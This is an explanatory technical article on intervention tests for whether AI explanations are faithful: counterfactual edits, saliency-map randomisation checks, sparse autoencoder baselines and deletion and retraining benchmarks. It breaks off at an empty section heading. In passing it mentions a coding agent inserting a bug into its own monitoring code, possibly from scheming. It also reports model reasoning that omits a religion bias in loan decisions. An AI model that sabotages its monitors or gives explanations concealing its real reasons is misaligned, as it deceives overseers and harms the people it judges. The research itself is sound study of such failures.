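# Intervention tests for whether an explanation reflects an agent's real reasons

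## What an intervention test is and what it can show

An intervention test is an experiment that checks an explanation of a system's behaviour. An explanation here is a claim about what caused the behaviour, specific enough to predict what would change it. The experimenter deliberately changes one supposed cause (the intervention) and measures whether the behaviour then changes as predicted. Researchers use these tests on artificial neural networks because nobody can read the cause of a decision directly off the numbers inside a large network, while convincing accounts of the cause are easy to produce.

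The systems under test include image classifiers, reinforcement-learning agents and language-model agents. An image classifier assigns a label to a picture. A common explanation of its output is a saliency map, a picture or list of scores showing which parts of the input an attribution method ranks as important, though some of these maps look much the same after researchers randomise the network. A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn reward, often in a game. A language-model agent is a language model with tools that let it act. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, 2026) describes six that had email accounts, lasting file storage and unrestricted access to a computer's command line. Language models often write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before an answer or action. This text looks like an explanation, but researchers have to test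 whether it is correct. All these networks have activations, the numbers a network computes at an internal layer while processing an input. Researchers can record and overwrite these numbers, so an intervention can change the network's internal state as well as its input.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it names what caused the behaviour. It is plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that human ratings can only measure plausibility, because a judge who already knew how the model reached its decision would not need the explanation. An unfaithful explanation can also be useful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. The highlights would help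 people make better decisions, since sensible-looking ones go with correct answers, but they would have nothing to do with how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies, so it will be wrong for some inputs, and researchers need to know how closely it matches the model and on which inputs.

Psychologists have met the same problem in people. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, manipulated what influenced people's judgements and compared the measured influence with the reasons people gave. Passers-by who judged four identical pairs of stockings preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and virtually all denied it when asked. In another study, by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, participants read a job application in which the experimenters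 had varied five details, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Participants' reports of how these details affected their judgements correlated −0.31 with the real effects for how much they liked her and 0.94 for how intelligent they thought she was. Outsiders who never saw the application guessed the effects about as accurately, which suggested that both groups were drawing on common beliefs about what sways such judgements. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that some people may have denied a silly-looking cause out of embarrassment. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study concerned the causes of a decision and not people's awareness of deciding, but this doesn't undermine the finding about causes. People can report their reasons more accurately for some choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*,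 Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes or films. The weights people reported giving to each attribute matched the weights their choices revealed, with average correlations of 0.57 to 0.86, and their reports were more accurate than the estimates of observers who had seen the same choices.

### Observing and intervening

Even long observation of a system may not separate two causes that always occur together. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) showed this with two reinforcement-learning agents in a T-shaped maze. A reward pill lay at the end of one arm, and the type of floor, grass or sand, always corresponded to the side the pill was on. Both agents collected the pill almost every time. When it was on the left, each turned left with probability 0.996. The explanation "the agent goes where the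 pill is" fitted both agents equally well.

The researchers then moved the pill independently of the floor. Agent B still turned left for a pill on the left with probability 0.996, while agent A's probability dropped to 0.536, close to chance. When they changed the floor instead, agent A's turn followed it almost perfectly and agent B's was unaffected. The agents differed because agent A had trained only on mazes in which the floor and pill matched. Statisticians write the observed probability as P(left | pill left) and the experimental one as P(left | do(pill left)), where "do" means that someone set the pill's position rather than just observing it. An explanation is a claim about the experimental probability, which observation alone does not supply.

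A model's decision can agree with every step of its written chain of thought without depending on those steps, because a shortcut in the question can produce both. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) therefore counts a model as relying on its intermediate steps only if the decision still follows from them after the experimenter alters them.

### Three meanings of "reason"

Some disputes about whether an explanation is right happen because people use "reason" to mean different things. It can mean a feature of the input that the output depends on, such as the floor of the maze. An experimenter tests for such a feature by editing the input.

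It can also mean a state inside the network that carries the computation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, take as their standard case an experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model from Anthropic. Researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they suppressed an internal feature they had linked to Texas and substituted one for California, the model's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, even though the wording of the question stayed the same.

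It can also mean a motive, a goal that stays the same across situations but leads to different actions in them. *Why did my model do that?* gives the example of a coding agent that puts a bug into the code that monitors it. The agent may be scheming or just confused, and this single action is consistent with both.

Evidence for one of these need not be evidence for another. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave language models 1,500 pairs of synthetic mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typical of Black or of White Americans. Approval rates did not differ between the two groups, so the name was not a reason for the decision in the input sense. But the average difference between the groups' activations inside the network grew from layer to layer, and adding a multiple of that difference to the activations at certain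 layers reversed nearly all the decisions in some conditions. The network therefore contained a state that could change decisions, even though approval rates were equal without the intervention.

Inferring a motive from an internal state is no safer. Šekrst and Geld discuss an experiment in which researchers changed a model's choices by shifting its activations from a pattern described as "even numbers are rewarded" to one described as "penalized". The state evidently affects the choice, but it could be a belief, a record of the instructions or just a tendency towards certain outputs, and the intervention would have the same effect in each case. A model's explanations could also pass behavioural tests even if the real cause of its behaviour played no part in producing them, as *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out. Nisbett and Bellows's outsiders were in that position when they correctly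 guessed what affects a judgement of intelligence.

### How the test runs

The experimenter starts by turning the explanation into a prediction. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. While explaining a piece of code, Google's language model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function. The proposed explanation was that the parameter names "max" and "min" had misled the model. If so, neutral names should remove the error.

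Next comes a counterfactual edit, an intervention on a prompt, image or environment that changes one stated factor and keeps the rest. Here the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b". Because a language model can give different responses to the same prompt, they measured how often the error occurred over 30 responses to each version: 26 times before the edit and once after it. The effect of an edit is a simple difference:

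effect = rate of the behaviour under the edit − original rate

For the renamed parameters, this is 1/30 − 26/30, or about −83 percentage points. The minus sign means the edit made the behaviour rarer.

That figure alone doesn't show whether any change to the code would have had the same effect. The experimenter also needs to make a control edit, which is a comparable change to something the explanation treats as irrelevant, and compare the two effects. Some outputs are unstable. Karvonen and colleagues mention a story whose heroine changed from Sarah to Anna after minor rewording of the prompt. They filtered such cases out of their evaluation, along with edits that changed several things at once.

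Control edits also matter because a text explanation can mention many factors. Siegel, Camburu and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Probabilities Also Matter* that an explanation that copies the whole input gets a perfect score on any test that checks only for omitted influential words, even though it is worthless. Explanations should mention influential factors more often than uninfluential ones, and checking this requires editing both. They also measure how far the model's probabilities shift instead of whether its top answer flips, since a shift from 1% to 49% may leave the top answer unchanged while a much smaller shift from 49% to 51% can flip it.

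### Necessity, sufficiency and two sources of error

Removing a factor tests whether it was necessary for the behaviour. Supplying it alone, or adding it where it was absent, tests whether it is sufficient. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) applies both tests to a step in a model's reasoning. Removing the step should lower the model's confidence in its answer, and providing only that step should roughly restore the answer. The two tests can disagree even when both are done properly. If two clues in a prompt each suffice for a decision, deleting one changes nothing because the other remains, and a researcher who only deleted clues one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Other factors have an effect only in combination, as when a spark needs fuel to start a fire. Nisbett and Wilson allowed that many of their own manipulations may have been necessary but not sufficient, in which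 case participants who named some other cause as more important could have been right.

Sampling error is the easier of the two sources of error to handle. If the experimenter runs each version n times, independently, and finds a rate of p₀ for the original and p₁ under the edit, the standard error of the effect is about √[(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)) / n]. A margin of two standard errors either side of the measured effect will usually contain the true one. A fall from 80% to 75% over 30 runs of each version has a margin of about 21 points, so it could easily be chance. With 400 runs of each, the margin is about 6 points, which is still larger than the fall. The Gemma result, at −83 points, is well outside the margin even with 30 runs of each.

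More runs do not solve the off-distribution problem. An input or internal state is off-distribution when it is unlike anything the network meets in normal operation, so the network's response may be an artefact of that strangeness. If a network has learned from complete loan applications, deleting the income figure removes information but also creates a kind of form the network has never processed. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an attribution as faithful only if the edits behind it are of a type that the network's training covered. Many experiments on ordinary networks would fail that standard. Siegel and colleagues used a milder one. They inserted random adjectives and adverbs into sentences, had a language model judge which insertions made sense, and kept the best fifth, though some incoherent sentences still got through. Edits to activations are harder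 to check because nobody can tell by looking at a list of numbers that it is unnatural. Tripathy and Buckmann added 5 to 40 times the average difference between their two groups, which may have produced activations unlike any that a real application produces.

### An invented example

In an invented example, a loan-screening agent refuses an application and gives low income as its reason. A researcher has it screen the same application 400 times, and it refuses in 80% of the runs. It refuses in 75% when the researcher raises only the income, and in 20% when the researcher changes only the postcode.

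If the stated reason is the real one, raising the income should reduce refusals sharply and changing the postcode should have little effect, so the postcode edit serves as the control. Raising the income lowered the refusal rate by 5 points, and changing the postcode lowered it by 60. With a margin of about 6 points on each figure, the income edit may have had a small effect or none, while the postcode edit clearly had an effect. The explanation fails for this application and these edits, because low income was at most a minor part of why the agent refused.

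Income may still matter to the agent. The increase may have been too small to cross some threshold, or income may count only once the postcode is acceptable. The researcher could check the second possibility by changing both together. The researcher also hasn't shown that the postcode is sufficient for refusal. Testing that would require putting the original postcode into an application that the agent normally approves. The results might also differ for other applicants.

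The experiment also doesn't show what happens inside the network. The agent might give the stated income little weight and estimate the applicant's wealth from the postcode. "Low income" would then be wrong about the input feature but nearly right about the internal state, and the researcher would have to intervene on activations to check this. Running one form 1,200 times also cannot distinguish an agent that aims to keep certain neighbourhoods out from one that has absorbed a correlation in its training data, and it provides no evidence that the agent deliberately concealed its reason.

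Real effects can be much smaller than this. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) tested language models on 2,500 synthetic loan applications, each in paired versions that differed in one attribute. Claude Sonnet 4, another Anthropic model, approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when the form gave them a minority religion. When the decision flipped between versions, its chain of thought cited religion in only 12.4% of responses. In one pair, it rejected one version because of the applicant's debt-to-income ratio but decided in the other that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Someone who read only one of those two responses would have had no reason to be suspicious. An effect of 3.7 points would also have fallen within the invented test's margin of error.

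## Randomising the network to test saliency maps

The invented loan agent gave one factor as its reason, so the researcher could edit that factor and count refusals. A saliency map instead scores every pixel of a picture, often tens of thousands of them, and people tend to judge it by whether the highlighted region looks like the object. A quick way to check the map is to keep the picture the same and replace the network's weights with random numbers. The weights are the adjustable numbers that connect the network's units, and they store everything it learns. If the map shows what the network learned, it should therefore change.

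### How gradient-based maps work

An image classifier computes a score S_c for each class c from the pixel values x₁, …, x_d. The simplest saliency map is the gradient of the score for the chosen class:

E(x)ᵢ = ∂S_c/∂xᵢ

The value at pixel i is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel gets slightly brighter and the others stay fixed. Software gets all the values in one backward pass, starting from the score and multiplying derivatives layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. Plain gradient maps look speckled, and several variants look cleaner:

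- Guided Backpropagation sets negative gradient values to zero whenever the backward pass goes through a ReLU, a unit that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise.
- Grad-CAM takes the coarse images ("feature maps") in the last convolutional layer, weights each by the average gradient of the score with respect to it, adds them up and keeps the positive part.
- Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline picture, typically all zeros, to the real one, and multiplies each pixel's average by that pixel's difference from the baseline.

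Guided Grad-CAM multiplies guided backpropagation by Grad-CAM, and "gradient × input" multiplies the plain gradient by the pixel values. Researchers draw similar maps for other networks, including agents that play Atari games.

### The two tests

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed one test that randomises a network's weights and another that randomises its training labels. In the weight test, they drew a map for a trained network, replaced trained weights with random numbers and drew the map again for the same picture. They randomised the whole network at once, cumulatively from the output layer down to the input ("cascading" randomisation), and one layer at a time with the others intact. The cascading version shows how quickly a map changes as more layers lose their trained weights, and the single-layer version shows which layers the map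 depends on.

For the label test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels. It could only do this by memorising them, and it did no better than guessing on new pictures. They then compared its maps with those from a network trained on the true labels. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produces the same map as one trained on the true diagnoses, the map cannot be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

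The researchers tested Inception v3, a large classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, and small networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). They randomised Inception v3 in 17 blocks. They compared maps with four measures: the rank correlation of signed pixel scores; the rank correlation of their absolute values; the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in local patches; and the correlation between summaries of edge directions. To find the values these measures give for unrelated images, they compared gradient maps of 50 ImageNet pictures with random noise. All four measures were within 0.002 of zero.

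The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps did not change in the cascade on any of the networks. After label shuffling, the Guided Backpropagation map changed somewhat but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. The researchers also tested an Inception v4 network trained to estimate children's bone age from X-rays. Its Guided Backpropagation map was practically indistinguishable from the map for a copy with entirely random weights, so a doctor could not have told from the map whether the network had been trained.

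The results for Integrated Gradients and gradient × input depended on the similarity measure. On Inception v3, the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The other three measures still showed similarity, and the shape of a bird remained visible in the maps after several blocks had been randomised.

### Two weights and an edge detector

The paper's illustration is a function with two weights, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, which can represent a network with two pixels as input. Its gradient is (w₁, w₂). If training produced the weights (3, −1) and randomisation replaces them with (−0.5, 2), the gradient map changes in the same way and passes the test. A map that marks edges, for example by giving both pixels the value |x₁ − x₂|, doesn't depend on the weights, so it stays the same and fails.

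Integrated Gradients gives a split result here too. For this function and an all-zero baseline, its map is (w₁x₁, w₂x₂). For a picture with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the map is (3, 0) before randomisation and (−0.5, 0) after it. Rescaling each map so that its largest entry has size 1 gives (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and taking absolute values makes them identical. The dark pixel scores zero whatever its weight is, so both maps follow the picture's pattern, and after rescaling only the sign shows that the network has changed.

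An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness in an image without using a trained network. Adebayo and colleagues found that its output closely resembles some saliency maps, especially those from Guided Backpropagation. This resemblance helps explain why such maps convince people. When the map for a photograph labelled "bird" highlights the bird's outline, viewers see the evidence where they expected it and take the match as confirmation.

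An untrained network can produce outlines in a saliency map. Adebayo and colleagues showed this with a network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over the picture, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights for whichever of the nine surrounding ReLUs are switched on. In a uniform patch of sky, the same ReLUs are on around every pixel, so the gradient is the same at every pixel. Near an edge, different ReLUs are on, so the gradient changes. This happens whether the filter is random or trained.

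### What a failure and a pass establish

A map that stays the same whatever the weights are cannot show what the network learned, though it may still reflect the network's architecture. Passing the test shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way. In the two-weight example, a faulty program that returned (w₂, w₁) would pass as easily as the correct gradient, although it would credit each pixel with the other's influence. To find out whether a map marks the right pixels, researchers have to change the pixels. A test called ROAR, for example, removes them and retrains the network.

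In practice, experimenters compare only a few networks, on particular pictures, rather than trying every possible set of weights. Two similar maps could therefore mean either that the method ignores the weights or that both networks respond to the same parts of those pictures. Most objections to the published verdicts come from this ambiguity.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of task had skewed the results. An MNIST picture contains a digit and nothing else, so a random network that responds to the picture at all may well respond to the digit, and a correct map would highlight it for either network. In causal terms the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which pictures the experimenters use. Yona and Greenfeld therefore wanted to average over tasks t:

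effect of training on the map of x = Σₜ P(t | x) × (map from a network trained on t − map from a random network)

They built tasks in which training should move the network's response to a different part of the picture. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from cut ones. Guided Backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks, even on an ordinary whole digit. In another, they paired ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso with a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted both pictures when the network was random, but only the espresso after training.

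Yona and Greenfeld's evidence is a set of example maps that they judged by eye. Adebayo and colleagues had warned against this practice, but here the design of the task fixed the right answer in advance. The examples are enough to refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the weights, since one clear change in its maps would refute it. They don't answer the objection to the bone-age map, which gave no sign of what training had added, even if it was correct for both networks.

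### Problems with the measurement

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) begins with a conflict between weight randomisation and another test. Binder and colleagues replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each picture with blurred patches, one after another, and measured how far the network's prediction fell. Guided Backpropagation did much better on this test than the plain gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, though it had done worse than all three under weight randomisation. Binder and colleagues concede that blurring makes pictures somewhat unnatural, so they don't treat this test as a perfect measure either.

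Part of their explanation is that the similarity measures give noisy maps better scores. SSIM includes a factor that depends on the covariance of the two maps within each patch. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance near zero, so they score as maximally different, which counts as the best possible result. Plain gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, so some of their apparent sensitivity to the weights may be due to noise.

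The order of randomisation also matters. A cascade from the top leaves the lower layers trained until near the end, and features that were strongly active there tend to dominate the output even through random weights. Binder and colleagues proved a version of this for a single unit. Suppose two equally large groups of inputs feed the unit, and every input in one group is at least ten times as strong as any in the other. By their formula, the chance that the weaker group outweighs a positive contribution from the stronger one is at most about 3%. In networks with skip connections, which copy activations past a layer, randomising that layer may barely alter the output. Binder and colleagues found that class scores on ResNet-34, which has such connections, were still clearly correlated before and after randomisation. A faithful map should then stay similar too, and would be penalised under the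 test.

They still accept that a map should depend on the weights. They advise using randomisation only to test whether a map changes at all, and no longer ranking methods by how much their maps change.

Later experiments traced some failures to causes other than a general insensitivity to the weights. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) reports the effect of removing the final multiplication from Integrated Gradients. On images, this roughly halved the SSIM between the maps before and after randomisation. On a text classifier, the method passed with or without the multiplication, because each word's score is summed over many internal dimensions, and the input's pattern largely cancels out in the sum.

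The result of a randomisation test can depend as much on the network's design as on the saliency method. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) scored four methods by eye on three detectors, using 15 detections. All four scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, the two versions of Guided Backpropagation scored 1 and the two versions of Integrated Gradients scored 5. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs for Guided Backpropagation to modify, so the method reduces to the plain gradient there.

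Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. Their "smooth" version averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the picture before comparing, and randomises from the bottom layer up. Their "efficient" version drops the comparison of pixels. It randomises the whole network and measures how much more disordered the map becomes, using the entropy ξ of its values:

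score = (ξ after − ξ before) / ξ before

Averaging out the noise hurt the gradient-based methods most, which is consistent with Binder and colleagues' argument. Under the entropy version, Guided Backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient, reversing the 2018 order. Hedström and colleagues also measured how consistently each test behaved under small and large disturbances, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Across their settings, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69, and the entropy version scored modestly higher, between 0.55 and 0.74. Maps of pure random numbers didn't always come last, even under the entropy version. Every real method's maps changed to some degree when they randomised the network, so all the methods passed the yes-or-no version, including Guided Backpropagation, which had failed in 2018.

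Researchers still use the test on new methods. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) applied it to a method for explaining how far apart a network places two items. In 11 of 12 conditions, the map produced after shuffling weights had a correlation between −0.18 and 0.30 with the original. In the other condition, which shuffled only the fourth layer, the correlation was 0.92. The method passes if the question is only whether the map depends on the network's weights, but the map evidently depends little on that layer.

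### Random networks and sparse autoencoders

The same check applies to tools that describe a network's internal states. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and got apparently significant brain responses from a standard analysis. The paper proposes treating a random network as the null hypothesis, which it calls a low bar. A finding about a trained network should count only if it is clearly stronger than what the same method finds after the network is randomised.

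Sparse autoencoders have caused the most argument. These are smaller networks that learn to reconstruct another network's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. A language model usually labels each feature after reading the texts that activate it. Researchers score each label by testing whether a language model can use it to predict where else the feature will be active.

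In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They used automated metrics to score the interpretability of 100 features from each autoencoder. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped on the largest model and differed more on the smallest models. As a control, they fed a trained model a fresh random vector each time a word appeared, and the scores dropped to near chance. The scoring therefore responds to structure, but apparently to structure that survives in an untrained network. They suggest that this structure comes from language itself, because most words and topics are rare, and that random layers preserve or even sharpen it.

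Defenders answered that the score was at fault. In the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, participants cited a reply in which the researcher Leo Gao said he would strongly bet that features from random networks are much worse. Another participant attributed the high scores to features that respond to a single token (a word or piece of a word). The label "active on this token" is easy to write and to predict from. Participants also quoted a control experiment that Anthropic ran in 2023 on a one-layer model with random weights. Many of that model's features responded to a single token, and the researchers could not find sensible meanings for the others.

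Heap and colleagues' data support this answer. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, whereas in the random models they still responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing extra in a trained network.

But blaming the score also weakens researchers' earlier claims that their features were real, because they had cited the same scores as evidence. Other work gives independent reasons to distrust these scores. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, point out that the usual procedure mixes up how interpretable a feature is with how well the language model described it. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the standard suite of quality measures and concluded that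 researchers should stop using two of them.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the trained language model unchanged and randomised parts of the autoencoder. They first tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs accounted for about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them the most common ones. On two real models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, an autoencoder whose feature directions had to stay close to random starting values nearly matched a fully trained one on label scores (0.87 against 0.90) and matched it on causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). In the causal editing test, researchers swap feature values to change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others.

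The "close to random" constraint still allowed a good deal of learning. It required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction, which leaves room for a learned component with 0.6 of the direction's length. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02. When the researchers froze the directions completely, causal editing fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and the share of variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Those are real losses, though 0.6 is still a high editing score for random directions. Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of how the field evaluates sparse autoencoders rather than a verdict on the tool, and they recommend their frozen versions as a baseline that new designs should beat by a wide margin.

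Even in ordinary training, much of what a sparse autoencoder learns depends on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed that sets an autoencoder's starting weights. For an autoencoder with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. A labelled feature cited in an explanation may therefore have no counterpart in another, equally good autoencoder of the same network.

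## Removing the flagged features, with and without retraining

Deletion is the simplest way to check whether an explanation picked out the right parts of an input, which weight randomisation does not settle. The experimenter removes the words or pixels that the explanation ranks highest and measures how far the output falls.

### Deleting words

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned deletion into two standard scores. Their benchmark contains seven text datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. Suppose a model gives its predicted answer for text x the probability m(x), and an explanation picks out a set of words r. Then:

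comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

If a model is 90% confident that a review is positive, 40% confident without the flagged words and 85% confident when given only those words, comprehensiveness is 0.50 and sufficiency is 0.05. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. For methods that score every word instead of choosing a set, DeYoung and colleagues took the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averaged the results.

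On film reviews, ranking words at random gave a comprehensiveness of 0.058. Attention weights, which a network uses to combine information from different words, gave 0.129, and gradients gave 0.142. LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on many altered copies of the text, gave 0.187. Attention agreed best with the evidence people had marked, although it had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three methods. On e-SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, attention (0.105) was only slightly above random ranking (0.081), while gradients scored 0.180 and LIME 0.437. LIME has an advantage because its scores come from the same kind of edit that the test uses.

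### Damage or lost evidence

The output may also fall just because the edited input is unlike the training data, whichever parts are removed. *ERASER* deletes words, and *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) notes that evaluations typically delete features or replace them with a fixed value. It argues for edits that keep the input similar to the training data.

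In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and a trained classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. New networks trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.5%. The damaged pictures therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, and the first network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such pictures.

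One remedy is to compare the explanation with random choices that do similar damage. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, keep the words an explanation ranks in the top fifth, remove the rest and calculate how much of the model's score survives:

share kept = (score with flagged words only − score for empty text) / (original score − score for empty text)

In their example, a model scores a film review 0.78 for positive sentiment, 0.72 when only "gorgeous" and "seductive" remain, and 0.50 for empty text. Measured from the empty-text score, the two words keep 0.22 of the original 0.28, or 79%. They then repeat the test with 50 random sets of the same number of words, and the explanation's win rate is the percentage of those sets that it beats. The random sets leave equally short fragments, so any damage common to all such fragments cancels out. *ERASER* had reported averages for random orderings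 but had not tested the difference statistically.

Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradients on seven language models and four English tasks, for 56 combinations. Under deletion, the explanation's win rate was below 50% in 18 of them, 14 of which used gradients. They call all 18 "anti-faithful", but only two had win rates below 40%, so most were close to chance. In one clear failure, the gradient method ranked "a" and "movie" above the adjectives in a review and lost to every random set.

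Results also depended on how the researchers removed words. Their second procedure replaced the unflagged words with text from other examples, which keeps the length natural but may introduce misleading evidence. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention's win rate was 86.4% under deletion and 42.6% under replacement. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, the rates were 77.3% and 77.5%. On long film reviews, replacement usually gave the higher rate. Matching the number of words evidently does not remove every artefact, and a single win rate depends partly on how the words were removed. Win rates that agree under both procedures, as Qwen's did on e-SNLI, are better evidence.

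### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues' remedy was to let a new network get used to the damage. Their procedure, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), has five steps:

1. Train a classifier, and use a saliency method to rank the pixels of every training and test picture.
2. In each picture, replace the top-ranked 10% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from random starting weights on the altered training pictures.
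4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures.
5. Train and test five such networks and average their accuracies, then repeat the process with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels removed.

A better ranking should make accuracy fall faster. Hooker and colleagues used a standard network design, ResNet-50, on ImageNet, on Birdsnap (bird species) and on Food-101 (dishes). They included two baselines that take no account of the trained network: a random ranking and a Sobel filter, which is an edge detector. These are the accuracies (%) after removing 90% of pixels:

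| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 76.7 | 66.7 | 84.5 |
| Random | 63.5 | 38.1 | 68.4 |
| Sobel edges | 65.9 | 44.3 | 69.6 |
| Plain gradient | 66.8 | 56.1 | 78.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2 | 60.3 | 80.9 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.4 | 59.8 | 75.7 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (gradient) | 11.1 | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| VarGrad (gradient) | 10.4 | 9.2 | 15.7 |

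The three basic methods did worse than random at this level, though Guided Backpropagation was slightly better than random when only 10% of pixels were removed. The methods in the last two rows combine 15 maps, each made from a slightly noisy copy of the picture. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the maps before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages without squaring, did not help. On Birdsnap, networks still reached 65.0% accuracy after the 90% of pixels it ranked highest were removed.

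Squaring helps partly because a strongly negative gradient can mark an important pixel, which a ranking by signed value would put last. But squaring a single map made it only slightly better than random, and Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain why combining squared maps helped much more.

### What a second network can hide

Suppose the loan forms in the earlier invented example record both a postcode and a district, and each determines the other. Half the applicants live in one district and half in another. A network refuses everyone from one district and approves everyone from the other, which matches every label in its training data. It uses only the postcode, so a faithful explanation ranks the postcode first.

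If a researcher blanks the postcode and keeps the same network, it gives every applicant the same answer and accuracy drops from 100% to 50%. Blanking the district changes nothing. Plain deletion correctly identifies which field the network uses. If the researcher instead blanks the postcode in all the training forms and trains a new network, that network learns to use the district and is again 100% accurate. Blanking the district and retraining also gives 100%. ROAR gives the right and the wrong explanation the same score, because a second network can switch to the duplicate. (Networks can also contain backup components, which cause similar trouble for activation patching.)

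Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that duplicates can hide an effect, and they test several levels of pixel removal partly so that a sudden fall in accuracy will show when the last duplicate is gone. In the loan example, accuracy falls to 50% once both fields are blank, but this shows only that the two fields together hold the information, not which one the first network used.

This limit applies to ROAR generally. The retrained network is a different network, so its accuracy depends on what information remains in the data as well as on what the first network used. A fall in accuracy is more informative than no fall. If the first network had used none of the removed features, a new network could learn the same function from the remaining data and do equally well. A clear fall therefore suggests that the first network used at least some of the removed features, as long as retraining went well.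 Random removal also lowers accuracy, so a fall supports an explanation only if it is larger than the fall from random removal.

Hooker and colleagues' artificial data illustrate the difference between the two questions. Each example had 16 features, all containing a shared random disturbance, but only four also contained the signal that determined the label. The researchers tested a ranking that put the other 12 first. Accuracy fell early without retraining but held with retraining until those 12 were gone, and the researchers concluded that the early fall was misleading. But giving the 12 features some weight helped the first model, which was fitted by least squares, estimate the disturbance and subtract it from the other four. The first model could therefore depend on those features even though a retrained model didn't need them.

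### Leaks, blurry maps and repairs

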